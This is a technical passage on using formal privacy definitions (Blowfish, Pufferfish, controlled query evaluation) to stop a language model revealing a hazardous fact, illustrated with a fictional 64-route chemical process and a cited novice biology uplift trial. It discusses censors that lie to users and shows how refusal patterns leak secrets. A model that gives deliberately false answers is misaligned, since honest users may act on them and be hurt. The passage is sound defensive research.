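The constraints in a policy address a weakness that He and colleagues illustrate with a chain of published totals. A table has one attribute with k possible values, and c₁ to c_k count the records with each value. Earlier publications disclosed the sums c₁ + c₂, c₂ + c₃, and so on up to c_{k−1} + c_k. These k − 1 sums don't determine the k counts, but anyone who learned one count could work out the rest.

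Now a differentially private mechanism publishes every count with independent Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. Suppose there are four values with true counts of 30, 20, 40 and 10, so the public sums are 50, 60 and 50. The noisy counts come out as 41, 29, 33 and 13. An adversary can estimate c₁ in four ways:

- directly, as 41;
- from the second count, as 50 − 29 = 21;
- from the third, as 50 − 60 + 33 = 23;
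- from the fourth, as 50 − 60 + 50 − 13 = 27.

The average is 28, which is closer to the true 30 than any of the four estimates. In general, each estimate has a variance of 2/ε², and the average of all k has a variance of 2/(kε²). At ε = 0.1 and k = 1,024, averaging cuts the variance from 200 to about 0.2 and the typical error from 14 to 0.44. Rounding to the nearest whole number then gives the right answer about three times in four, and when it does, the public sums reveal the entire table.

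Blowfish avoids this by building the constraints into the definition of neighbours. Two neighbouring datasets must both satisfy the constraints and differ in at least one protected pair, and no smaller change may achieve the same thing. For example, if everyone knows how many men and women are in a table, changing one person's record from male to female forces an opposite change in someone else's. In the chain, raising one count by one lowers the next by one, and so on to the end, so neighbouring datasets differ in all 1,024 counts. Noise added to the whole histogram must then have a scale of 10,240 instead of 10. A better mechanism publishes a single count with noise of scale 10, from which readers can calculate the rest. Every count is then uncertain by about 14, which is the protection that differential privacy seemed to offer.

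The 40 laboratories that all name the same working route are a more extreme case. If the designer declares their agreement as a public constraint, the neighbours of a dataset in which all 40 name route 17 are the datasets in which all 40 name some other route. The sensitivity is then 80, which requires the same noise as Pufferfish did for these reports, but the designer doesn't have to specify any probabilities.

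However, the sensitivity can be very hard to compute. Xi He and colleagues prove that, for general constraints, even checking whether it is above zero is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They give a practical method for public counts that are *sparse*, meaning that each protected change raises at most one count and lowers at most one. The sensitivity of a full histogram is then at most twice the number of public counts. Four such counts can raise it from 2 to 8, because four people's records may have to change together before all the totals balance again. A set of public constraints representing scientific knowledge would be vastly larger and would seldom consist of counts.

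### Choosing between Blowfish and Pufferfish

Without constraints, Blowfish is a special case of Pufferfish. He et al. prove (Theorem 4.4) that it is equivalent to Pufferfish with the same discriminative pairs and the set of all priors that treat the records as independent. This extends Kifer and Machanavajjhala's result for differential privacy from the full graph to any graph.

With constraints, the proof covers only one direction. If the datasets that the constraints rule out are removed from the same independent priors and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, any mechanism that satisfies Pufferfish for these priors also satisfies Blowfish (Theorem 4.5). Xi He and colleagues conjecture the converse. A designer who has checked that a mechanism satisfies a constrained Blowfish policy therefore knows that neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart, but the paper has no theorem about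 how much the adversary's odds for each secret can change.

Blowfish is the better choice when the data consist of separate records and the links between them are hard rules, such as published totals. A designer can go through a policy graph and a list of totals with a colleague, who can say what is missing. Xi He and colleagues believe that people who are not privacy experts find this easier than specifying sets of distributions, though their evidence is anecdotal, from working with statisticians at the US Census. They also point out that the epsilons of successive answers add up under any Blowfish policy, which is not true of Pufferfish in general.

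Pufferfish is necessary when the links between facts are probabilistic. The statement "Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers" rules out no dataset, so it cannot be a public constraint, and a Blowfish policy cannot express it. The same applies to a chemist's hunch that route 17 is more promising than route 42.

### Secrets as sentences

Controlled query evaluation adds no noise. Biskup's (2016) overview of the field, *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, lists *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, a 1983 paper by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, among the basic works. In the simplest version, the database determines whether each statement in its language is true or false, so every yes-or-no question has a definite answer. The secrets are a list of sentences, and the user's background knowledge is another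 list. For each user, the system keeps a log of the background knowledge and all the answers so far. Before each reply, a program called the *censor* checks whether the log, together with the new answer, would logically imply a secret. If so, the censor refuses or returns a false answer.

In Biskup's example, a patient called Lisa has a broken arm and a broken leg. Users know that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is the combination of low workload and high costs. A user who asks about the arm gets a truthful yes, because only the low workload follows from the log at that point. When the same user asks about the leg, the system refuses to answer, because a second yes would reveal the high costs too, and so the secret. A filter that checked each answer separately would have allowed both answers, as with the three harmless questions about the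 fictional process.

A sentence on the list is a *potential secret*. The user may learn that it is false, but must never learn that it is true. Some policies instead contain *secrecies*, and the user must not learn whether these are true or false. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares twelve cases, which differ in the type of secret, whether the user knows what the policy protects, and whether the censor refuses, lies or does both. For a hazardous fact, potential secrets seem suitable if the only worry is that someone will confirm the working route. Ruling out other routes also shortens the search, however, which is a reason to protect false candidates as well.

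### Refusals that leak

Suppose a user of the three-setting example already knows the first and third settings. Four of the 64 routes remain, and one of them, route 17, has option C as its second setting. Three sentences are enough to show how a refusal can give a secret away:

- Background knowledge: if the second setting is C, route 17 works.
- Secret: route 17 works.
- Question: is the second setting C?

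Suppose the second setting is C. A simple censor checks the true answer and refuses because "yes" would imply the secret. If the second setting were A, the true answer would be "no", which implies no secret on the list, and the censor would give it. The censor therefore refuses only when the answer is "yes", so a user who understands how it works can infer that the second setting is C and that route 17 works. The refusal reduces four candidates to one, as a truthful answer would have.

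The fix is to test both possible answers. The censor adds "the second setting is C" to the log and checks whether the result implies a secret, then does the same with "the second setting is not C", and refuses if either does. It now refuses whatever the second setting is, so the user still has four candidates. The one exception is an answer that the log already implies, which the censor can safely repeat. Whether the censor refuses then depends only on the log and the policy, so a user who knows both learns nothing from a refusal. However, the censor also withholds harmless answers, such as "the second setting is not C" when the setting is A.

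*Glomarization FAQ* describes the same trap in everyday life. A person who never lies denies the crimes they didn't commit and declines to discuss only the minor offence they did commit, which reveals it to the police. To avoid this without lying, they must refuse to confirm or deny any of the accusations, including the false ones. A language model would reveal a working route in the same way if it corrected users who proposed a wrong route and declined to comment on the right one. With four possible routes, three corrections and one refusal would identify the one that works.

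Researchers later extended censors to *ontologies*, which are databases that include general rules about how categories relate and may leave some facts open. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020) compares two standards for such censors. Under the weaker standard, a censor's answers must never imply a secret. Under the stronger one, there must also be a possible database without the secret that would have produced the same answers. Some censors meet only the weaker standard, including the simple one in the three-sentence example, because its refusal reveals the secret even though the information it discloses does not.

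A censor that refuses every question would satisfy both standards, so researchers also look for censors that disclose as much as they safely can. Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, call a censor *optimal* if it maximises the answers while protecting the policy. There may be several. In Lisa's case, one optimal censor discloses the arm injury and another discloses the leg injury, and the policy gives no reason to prefer either. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids this arbitrary choice by giving only the answers that all the optimal censors would give, so Lisa's users learn about neither injury. This meets the stronger standard when users can join conditions only with "and", but not when they can also use "or".

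### Censors that lie

A lying censor has to inspect only the true answer, because a user cannot tell from an answer whether it is a lie. The difficulty is avoiding contradictions. Suppose "route 17 works" and "route 18 works" are both secrets, and the log implies that at least one of them is true. If the user asks about route 17, then "yes" implies the first secret and "no" implies the second. To avoid this, the censor must never let the log imply that at least one of the secrets is true.

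That is impossible if every candidate route is a secret. Everyone knows that one of the four remaining routes works, so the log implies "17 or 18 or 19 or 20" before anyone asks a question. A censor that denied all four in turn would contradict public knowledge and reveal that it had lied.

Biskup also describes a censor that combines the two methods. It lies when the truth would reveal a secret and the lie would not, and it refuses when both would. If a user asks about the four routes in order, this censor denies route 17 and route 18. The log then leaves only routes 19 and 20, so either answer about route 19 would imply a secret, and the censor refuses to answer about route 19 or route 20. The replies are "no", "no", refusal, refusal, whichever of the four routes works. A user who knows the method learns nothing, but a user who doesn't may believe both denials, though one could be false.

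Whether refusal or lying is better depends partly on whether users know what is secret. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, found that when users do not know, refusal can protect the same secrets with more useful answers. Biskup and Bonatti (2001), in *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets*, compared the two methods for users who do know. Lying has a further problem in a model that answers technical questions, because an honest user might act on a false setting and get hurt.

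### Certainty is the only leak that counts

Biskup's refusing, lying and combined censors all give the same guarantee, provided that the user's background knowledge does not already violate the policy. For every secret and every sequence of questions, some alternative database fits that background knowledge, would have produced the same replies, and does not contain the secret. The proof goes through the log one reply at a time. After each reply, some database still agrees with the whole log and lacks the secret, and the censor would have treated that database the same way up to that point.

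This guarantee holds without any randomness. Dwork and Roth show that a useful mechanism must be random if it is to protect against adversaries regardless of what they know, but their argument does not apply to controlled query evaluation, which fixes in advance what the user is assumed to know. The guarantee can therefore fail completely if the user knows one relevant fact that is missing from the log, or shares answers with someone who has a separate log.

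Even with a complete log, the guarantee does not limit how probable a secret becomes. Suppose the policy lists all 64 sentences of the form "route n works", and the censor uses the repaired refusal rule. A user can ask about the first two settings and get truthful answers, because at least four routes remain. The censor refuses to say whether the third setting is A, since a "yes" would single out one route, but it will say whether the setting is "A or B", since either answer leaves two. The user can then try both remaining routes, each of which has a 50 percent chance of working. The guarantee still holds, because the user is not certain which route works. A Pufferfish definition that paired every route with every other would forbid even the first exact answer, at any ε, because that answer rules out some routes entirely.

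A designer could require more protection by adding vaguer secrets. To leave every user with at least 16 candidates, the policy would have to protect "one of these 15 routes works" for every possible group of 15. There are about 160 trillion such groups, although a program could count the remaining candidates instead of listing every group. But a count is a poor substitute for a probability if an expert thinks one of the 16 is far more likely than the others.

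Controlled query evaluation is also limited by computation. The repaired rule answers Dwork and Roth's first objection to query auditing, that refusals leak information. Controlled query evaluation only partly answers their second, that checking for leaks can be infeasible or impossible. Biskup restricts queries on relational databases to a class of formulas that a theorem prover can always decide. Even with this restriction, which ordinary English lacks, Biskup reports that standard provers become inefficient.

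A designer would prefer controlled query evaluation to Pufferfish for a database with a formal query language, users whose knowledge is well documented, and answers that must be either exactly right or withheld. A hospital whose billing staff can query patient records comes close to meeting these conditions. The method also suits secrets that do little harm as long as nobody can prove them, such as Lisa's combination of workload and costs. But a working synthesis route is dangerous well before anyone can prove it, because someone with two candidates and a laboratory can test both.

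## Writing a hazardous fact as a secret

To protect a working chemical route with Pufferfish or Blowfish, the designer must express "this route works" as a statement about some protected data and pair it with a rival statement. Both steps are hard for a fact of chemistry, though they are easy for a patient's diagnosis.

### What counts as the data

For a language model, the protected data could be the training texts, the trained weights, or the facts of nature that the texts describe.

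If the corpus is the data, the mechanism is the training procedure and its output is the model. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) lists trained models among the outputs a mechanism can have, so this choice fits the formal definition. It is also convenient because the guarantee extends by post-processing to every answer the model gives, provided the system does not consult the corpus again, and would still hold if the developer published the weights.

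*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Repeated copies count as separate sequences, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times. Ignoring a tiny allowance for failure, one copy of a short document can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 7.4. With seven copies, the limit rises to e^14, about 1.2 million.

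A model can evidently supply facts without reproducing the texts it learned them from. Sinha and colleagues gave the model the openings of about a million training samples, and in no case did it reproduce the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Yet it correctly answered 11 percent of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a similar model trained without privacy protection.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. Models trained with differential privacy learned a fact only after it had appeared several times, and at stricter privacy settings they failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often. Differential privacy would therefore give some protection to a rare hazardous fact, but it may give none to a fact that many papers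 describe. Adding it at a later stage of training doesn't protect what a model has already learned. In a test on 250 articles from the original training data, accuracy did not differ significantly between models with private and ordinary fine-tuning.

Deleting documents has the same limitation. Kifer and Machanavajjhala point out that deleting a person's record does not prevent inferences about that person if other records carry the same information. They also note that people in a social network influence one another, and that deleting someone's data afterwards does not necessarily hide this influence. The paper that first described a route similarly influences every later paper that improves on the route or reports a failed attempt to repeat it, so deleting the original protects that document but leaves the fact in the later ones.

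If the weights are the data, the mechanism is whatever stands between the trained model and the user, such as a filter or a program that randomises answers. The secret might be "the model contains route 17", but the meaning of "contains" is unclear. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* distinguishes the facts a model encodes from the facts it knows. In its terms, a model knows a fact if it correctly answers differently phrased questions about it, including reversed ones. A model that reasons before it answers can know a fact it does not encode, by combining other facts or making an educated guess. A developer could therefore correctly certify that the weights do not encode route 17, even though users could still get it from the model.

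The weights can also be wrong. If a model's answers favour route 42 when only route 17 works, a guarantee about the weights protects incorrect information. And if the developer publishes the weights, users can access them directly, with no mechanism in between.

The remaining option is to treat nature as the data, so that the protected value is the working route. The closest formal precedent is *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020), which uses Pufferfish to protect facts about whole datasets and about the distributions they are drawn from. For example, a hospital might hide what share of its patients has a disease even though the disease's overall prevalence is public. A drug company might want to hide how effective its drug is, which is a fact about the world that its trial data reflect.

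In another of their examples, the records describe trials in a random chemical environment, and the secret is whether the probability of adding a certain compound to each trial is 0.2 or 0.8. If the mechanism publishes one trial exactly, the result can be 4 times as likely under one probability as under the other. If it publishes ten, the results can be 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. Each additional trial gives more evidence about the same secret, so the mechanism needs more noise as the dataset grows. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data is not enough, because other attributes may be correlated with it. One method that Zhang and colleagues propose sets the noise according to how strongly the secret influences the published quantities, and the designer has to supply a network of probabilities that describes this influence.

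A hazardous fact should be written as a secret about nature, since the designer wants to keep users from learning which route works, whatever the source. This is also the most demanding choice because a language model has no direct access to nature. The designer must specify how the working route affects the corpus, how the corpus affects the weights, and how the weights affect the answers.

### A rival for a fixed truth

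Bob's salary could easily have been $2,000 higher without changing the rest of the payroll. The alternative "route 42 works" is different because, if route 17 is the only route that works, the laws of chemistry determine that, and route 42 could not have worked instead in an otherwise similar world.

An adversary can be unsure of a fact even when it is fixed. The thousandth decimal digit of π is fixed, but anyone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably give each possible digit a 10 percent chance. Pufferfish priors represent this kind of ignorance, so an adversary can give both routes a non-zero probability.

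The difficulty is in the other half of the definition, which compares the probability of an answer if route 17 works with its probability if route 42 works. The designer can measure only the first, because the only version of the system was trained on texts from a world in which route 17 works. The second probability is undefined until the designer stipulates how the system would answer if route 42 worked.

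The framework allows such stipulations. Kifer and Machanavajjhala make them for hedging privacy, their compromise definition, where they specify directly how the data would evolve if each secret were true, without deriving this from a full prior. But no experiment can check the stipulation for route 42, and the measured leakage can depend heavily on it.

The simplest stipulation exchanges the labels "17" and "42" throughout the corpus and changes nothing else. Suppose experts know that a supporting fact, F, is true if route 17 works and false if route 42 works, and the system answers questions about F correctly 90 percent of the time. Exchanging the labels leaves F true, so a "yes" is equally likely with either version of the corpus and the leakage is zero. But a user who knows the connection and started with even odds will be 90 percent sure, after a "yes", that route 17 works.

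A more careful stipulation would make F false in the alternative world. The probabilities of a "yes" are then 0.9 and 0.1, so their ratio is 9 and ε is about 2.2. The leakage has risen from zero to more than most designers would accept, although the mechanism is the same. The designer must then also decide what else would be different if F were false, and there is no natural place to stop.

One could avoid imaginary chemistry by comparing a corpus that describes route 17 with one that doesn't. A developer could, at some expense, train a model on each and compare their answers. But Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with differential privacy tend to produce false statements about things they have failed to learn, so the second model would probably give various wrong routes rather than no answer. The pair would also protect only whether the corpus contains a description of the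 route, which means protecting a document rather than the fact itself.

Glukhov and colleagues specify a hazard without naming a rival. They list the questions that a malicious user wants answered and, for each question, the set of answers that would give the user forbidden knowledge. If a user gives the dangerous answer a probability of p₀ before the conversation and p₁ after it, the leakage is

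p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀).

For a user who starts with 64 equally likely routes, learning one of the three settings produces a leakage of 0.09, learning two produces 0.69, and learning all three produces 4.16. Most of the leakage comes from the last step, when the user becomes certain. Becoming certain of a wrong route adds no leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues consider it acceptable. It would violate a Pufferfish definition that pairs every route with every other, because the odds between the wrong route and each of the others have gone from even to infinite.

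The rival still matters, though, because to update on an answer by Bayes' rule, a user must judge how likely that answer would have been if some other route worked. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, a language model played the adversary, so they could read p₀ and p₁ directly from its output probabilities. A guarantee for all users can't rely on such readings, so it needs assumptions about how each user would interpret the answers.

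### One route among 64

After choosing the data and a rival, the designer decides how much of the fact each pair should cover. The effect of this choice is easy to calculate for the fictional process, which has three settings with four options each. The dataset is a single record whose value is the one working route. An adversary considers all 64 possible routes equally likely, so the true route starts with a probability of 1.6 percent. The designer sets ε = 1.

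The full policy graph joins every route to every other, so after any output the odds of the true route against each rival can be at most e to 1. If the adversary now gives the true route a probability of p, each of the 63 rivals must therefore have a probability of at least p/e. The probabilities add up to 1, so

p + 63p/e ≤ 1, which gives p ≤ e/(e + 63) ≈ 4.1 percent.

The attribute graph joins only routes that differ in a single setting. Routes that differ in one, two or three settings are therefore one, two or three steps apart, and the limits on the odds are e, e² and e³. Each setting has three wrong options, so 9 routes differ from the true one in one setting, 27 in two settings and 27 in all three. The sum becomes

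p × (1 + 9/e + 27/e² + 27/e³) ≤ 1.

The bracket equals (1 + 3/e)³, which gives

p ≤ (e/(e + 3))³ ≈ 10.7 percent.

Simple mechanisms reach both limits. For the full graph, the mechanism names the true route with probability 4.1 percent and otherwise names one of the other 63 at random. For the attribute graph, it reports each of the three settings separately, giving the correct option with probability e/(e + 3), or 47.5 percent, and otherwise one of the three wrong options at random. The second mechanism is more informative because a protected change affects only one of the three reports.

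A belief of 10.7 percent is still useful to someone with a laboratory, who can test routes one after another. With no help, finding the right route takes 32.5 tests on average. With the full-graph mechanism, it takes 31.7 if the user tests the reported route first and then the others in any order. With the attribute-graph mechanism, it takes 19 in the best order, which starts with the reported route, continues with the routes that differ from it in one setting, and then moves to those that differ in two or more. The attribute graph therefore reduces the average number of tests by more than 40 percent, even though ε = 1 might seem strict to a designer.

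Lowering ε can compensate for the attribute graph's weaker protection. At ε = 1/3, the attribute graph allows a factor of at most e between any two routes, the same as the full graph at ε = 1, and caps the belief in the true route at 3.2 percent. The value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the graph.

If the first setting is already in every textbook, the designer might use a partitioned graph, with edges only between routes that share that setting. The system may then state the setting exactly. Sixteen routes remain, and at ε = 1 the cap is e/(e + 15), or 15.3 percent. This concession is sensible because hiding a setting that is common knowledge would inconvenience honest users and barely slow anyone else down.

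The designer also chooses the number of routes, here 64. With ten options per setting instead of four, there are 1,000 routes, and the cap under the full graph falls to 0.27 percent. The guarantee looks 15 times stronger, but a competent user may know that most of the extra routes are hopeless. For a user who has already narrowed the list to four routes, the cap is 47.5 percent however many the designer lists.

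### When several routes work

So far we have assumed that exactly one route works. Real problems often have several solutions, and the pair "route 17 works" and "route 42 works" is then invalid, because both statements could be true.

A designer can fix this by pairing "route 17 works" with "route 17 does not work", and doing the same for the other 63 routes. The dataset then has 64 records, each a yes or a no. Suppose three routes work, and the mechanism reports on every route by randomised response at ε = 1, so each report is true with probability 73 percent. This satisfies the Blowfish definition, since a protected change affects one record and one report.

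On average the system lists 18.6 routes as working. About 2.2 of them do, or 11.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent of all 64 routes. This increase is exactly the change in odds that ε = 1 permits for each route. But the user needs only one working route, and the list has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one, even though the designer has protected every route individually.

Protecting only the route that the designer knows about is worse. If the adversary regards the routes as independent, a mechanism that protects route 17 may reveal that routes 42 and 58 work without any leakage under the definition. The designer also cannot list a working route that nobody at the company has discovered, although a capable model might still help a user find it.

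The designer needs to protect something closer to "at least one of these routes works, and the user knows which". A policy could contain secrets about several records together, as He and colleagues note. With 64 routes there are 2^64 possible sets of working routes, about 18 billion billion. A designer who joined all of these sets with edges would have to make a world in which no route works look almost the same as one in which every route does. The system could then say very little about the process, even to someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

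### Statements and skills

A person who knows the working route still needs materials, equipment and manual skill to carry it out, and some of that skill is hard to put into words. Conversely, a model might help someone succeed without stating anything on the designer's list, for instance by explaining why an attempt went wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together model a way of producing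 a virus. They received objectives but no instructions.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

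The low success rates make the main comparison weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models also often got further even when its final result was no better. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at cell culture needed fewer attempts.

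Results also varied by task. Participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69 percent of the group with models succeeded at this task, compared with 55 percent of the other group. They had more trouble with a task that required choosing exact DNA fragments and reagents, because the models often gave wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them.

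None of this sets an upper limit on the danger from current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill at prompting all improve. In other ways, though, the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

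The trial gives designers a reason not to treat the statement as the whole hazard. Both groups could look up explanations on the internet, yet more than 90 percent of each failed to complete the core sequence. A list of secret statements could therefore restrict many answers that give a beginner very little practical ability, and miss advice that helps a user through the difficult steps.

Pufferfish cannot easily treat a user's ability as another secret. Its definition compares the system's outputs in two states of the protected data, and the user's skill is not part of that data. "Route 17 works" is true or false whatever the system says, and the mechanism limits what the answers reveal about it. But the answers may themselves make "This user can carry out route 17" true. A designer can turn some know-how into further statements, such as how precisely someone must control the second setting,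 and protect those too. The specification would still not cover manual dexterity or the judgement that comes from looking at many samples.

### Categories, thresholds and lists

Developers in 2026 describe hazards much more broadly than Pufferfish requires. A usage policy might prohibit help with biological weapons, and a classifier or the model itself then determines whether a request belongs to that category. Glukhov and colleagues used one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select their test questions, keeping only those it flagged as unsafe. A category can cover methods that the policy's author has never heard of, but it does not specify how much a permitted answer may reveal, and its boundary depends on the classifier.

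Capability thresholds concern the abilities of a whole model. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, for example, are thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Such thresholds can take skill into account, because the developer can ask what people would be able to do with the model's help, and trials like the one by Hong and colleagues provide evidence on this. But a judgement about the whole model doesn't determine how much one answer about the second setting would contribute, so a threshold can show that safeguards are necessary without providing the numbers for a leakage budget.

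A Pufferfish specification would supply those numbers, but the designer has to write down each statement, its alternatives, and the probability of each possible answer under each of them. Glukhov and colleagues' approach lies between the two. For a multiple-choice question, the set of dangerous answers is easy to write down because it contains a single option. For an open question, it contains every text that conveys the forbidden knowledge, in any wording and at any level of detail. Nobody can list these texts, so in practice a classifier would have to recognise them, and its mistakes would become mistakes in the specification.

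A precise specification also creates a new danger, because the policy itself can reveal much of the secret. Suppose the process really had ten adjustable factors with four options each, which gives about a million combinations, and an outsider did not know which factors mattered. A policy that listed the 64 candidate routes would settle seven of the ten factors. Identifying one route among the million takes 20 bits of information, of which the policy would reveal 14 and the mechanism would protect only six.

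The choice of pairs can reveal which route works. He and colleagues warn that a specification may leak information if it depends on the protected data. Suppose a designer who knows that route 17 works pairs it with each of the 63 others and leaves out the pairs between wrong routes because they seem unnecessary. Every edge in the resulting graph meets at route 17, so anyone who sees the graph can tell that route 17 works. The full graph includes every pair, 2,016 edges in all, so it does not reveal which route works, but it still lists the candidates.

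The designer could keep the specification confidential, but then outside experts could not check whether it omits an obvious route or an obvious rival. The specification also may not stay confidential. If the system gives exact answers about seven factors and noisy answers about the other three, users can find the sensitive factors by repeating questions and seeing which answers vary. To conceal those factors, the system would have to add noise to its answers to harmless questions as well, and honest users would lose accurate answers about the whole process.

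## Stating what the adversary believes

The designer's last choice, after naming the secret and its rivals, is Θ, the set of priors. Each prior combines an adversary's initial odds for the secrets with expectations about the rest of the data if a given secret is true. Kifer and Machanavajjhala point out that their definition uses only probabilities conditional on a secret, so only the expectations affect the leakage.

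A novice considers all 64 routes equally likely, while an expert is sure that either route 17 or route 42 works. Both ask whether a textbook fact, F, is true, and the system truthfully answers "yes". The novice doesn't know that F is related to the process, so they expect a "yes" with the same probability whichever route works and learn nothing about the secret. The expert knows that F is usually true if route 17 works and usually false if route 42 works, so the same answer is strong evidence for route 17. If they swapped beliefs about the routes but kept their own knowledge of F, the leakage to each would stay the same. Choosing Θ therefore mostly means stating which links between facts users might know.

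The guarantee covers people with any initial level of confidence short of certainty, so it excludes only someone who already knows the working route or has already ruled it out. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that the working route is 17 rather than 42 is still covered, and at ε = 0.5 an answer can raise that confidence to at most 99.94 percent.

### One prior or every prior

A guarantee that holds for one prior can fail badly against adversaries with other beliefs. Kifer and Machanavajjhala give an algorithm for publishing a count under such a guarantee. A hospital with 1,000 patients might specify one adversary, who thinks that each patient independently has a 30 percent chance of having diabetes. At ε = 0.5, if 300 patients have diabetes, the algorithm almost always publishes that number and certifies that it is exact. It adds ordinary noise only if the count is below about 207 or above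 about 414, which would surprise this adversary. The exact count is safe against the specified adversary, whose uncertainty about the other 999 patients hides any one patient's record. But a nurse who knows the other 999 records can subtract the number of diabetics among them from the total and find out whether the remaining patient has diabetes.

A designer who writes Θ with only the novice in mind makes the same mistake. The truthful answer about F has zero leakage under that Θ, whatever the expert does with it.

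At the other extreme, Θ could contain every possible prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove (Theorem 3.1) that a mechanism must then make every pair of possible datasets hard to tell apart. This is because Θ includes, for any two datasets, an adversary who is sure that the data is one of them. The two datasets differ in somebody's record, so some discriminative pair separates them, and for this adversary the Pufferfish inequality compares the two datasets directly.

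In the university lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) illustrates the loss of accuracy with a count of cancer patients. The output has to look much the same whether everybody in the table has cancer or nobody does, so the noise must grow in proportion to the size of the table. For 10,000 people and ε = 0.5, Laplace noise would need a scale of 20,000.

A question-answering system would be no more useful. If the protected data includes every fact that users can ask about, Θ includes someone who believes that route 17 works only if one river is longer than another, so the system would have to randomise its answers about rivers. At ε = 0.5, its guaranteed accuracy on even one yes-or-no question could not exceed 62 percent. If it divided the same ε equally among ten questions and randomised each answer separately, it would be right 51 percent of the time.

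The lecture also presents a more general theorem, which Machanavajjhala and Daniel Kifer published in 2011. The theorem requires a mechanism to be only minimally useful, meaning that there are k possible datasets on which it almost always gives different outputs. For any such mechanism and any sensitive question with k possible answers, there is a prior under which all k answers are equally likely beforehand, but an adversary who sees the output almost always guesses the right one.

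For example, a hospital with 64,000 patients might publish its number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10, which satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.1. An adversary is convinced that the hospital has 1,000 cancer patients if chemical route 1 works, 2,000 if route 2 works, and so on up to 64,000. The noise is far smaller than the gaps between these numbers, so the published count moves the adversary from complete ignorance to near certainty about which route works. A definition that covers every prior has to prevent even this, although the belief is absurd and the adversary will probably end up certain of a wrong route.

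The designer therefore has to leave out links that nobody could reasonably believe and keep those that a competent user might know. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) describes the same trade-off: if Θ is too narrow, it omits legitimate adversaries, and if it is too broad, the mechanism may be of little use.

### What a single link is worth

An adversary may have narrowed the secret to two possibilities and know that a harmless fact agrees with it 90 percent of the time. A truthful answer about the fact then multiplies the odds by 9, a leakage of ln 9, or about 2.2. Three such facts, if independent given the secret, can multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, a leakage of about 6.6. An adversary who started with even odds would then be 99.9 percent sure. All three facts agree with the secret 73 percent of the time, so this is the most likely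 outcome. If one disagrees, it cancels another, and the odds change by a factor of 9.

"Independent given the secret" means that, for someone who already knows the secret, learning one of the facts gives no information about the others. This assumption is as important as the 90 percent figure. If all three facts followed from the same measurement and always agreed, the second and third answers would add no information, and the factor would still be 9. So the designer must describe how the harmless facts depend on one another as well as how each depends on the secret.

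Now suppose the designer guessed 60 percent agreement instead of 90. The calculated leakage is then 0.41 for one fact and 1.2 for all three. A designer with a total budget of 1.5 would approve three truthful answers, expecting them to multiply the odds by at most 3.4, but the answers can multiply the odds by 729. The system's behaviour would not reveal the mistake, because the answers are the same in both cases and only the adversary's ability to interpret them differs.

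*Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reviews several shorter ways to state a correlation than writing out a full prior. The crudest is to count how many records vary together and multiply the noise by that number. A finer method assigns a coefficient between 0 and 1 to each pair of records. If one record has a coefficient of 0.1 with each of 19 others, the noise has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent records, whereas the crude method would make it 20 times as large. But if the true coefficient is 0.5, the noise should have been 10.5 times as large, and the mechanism leaks 3.6 times as much as the designer calculated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn that a coefficient may be too high or too low when the data's owner only partly knows the correlation.

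### Fitting the noise to the priors

Even with a good Θ, the designer needs a mechanism that satisfies the definition. For several years, researchers had mechanisms only for particular cases. Song and colleagues devised the first that works for any choice of secrets, pairs and priors, provided the true answer is a number. They call it the *Wasserstein mechanism*, after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

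In their example, four people are in close contact, and a health agency wants to publish how many of them have flu without revealing whether Alice does. The prior makes two infections the most likely number, with a probability of 50 percent, and gives some probability to every number from zero to four. The number that an adversary expects depends on whether Alice is ill:
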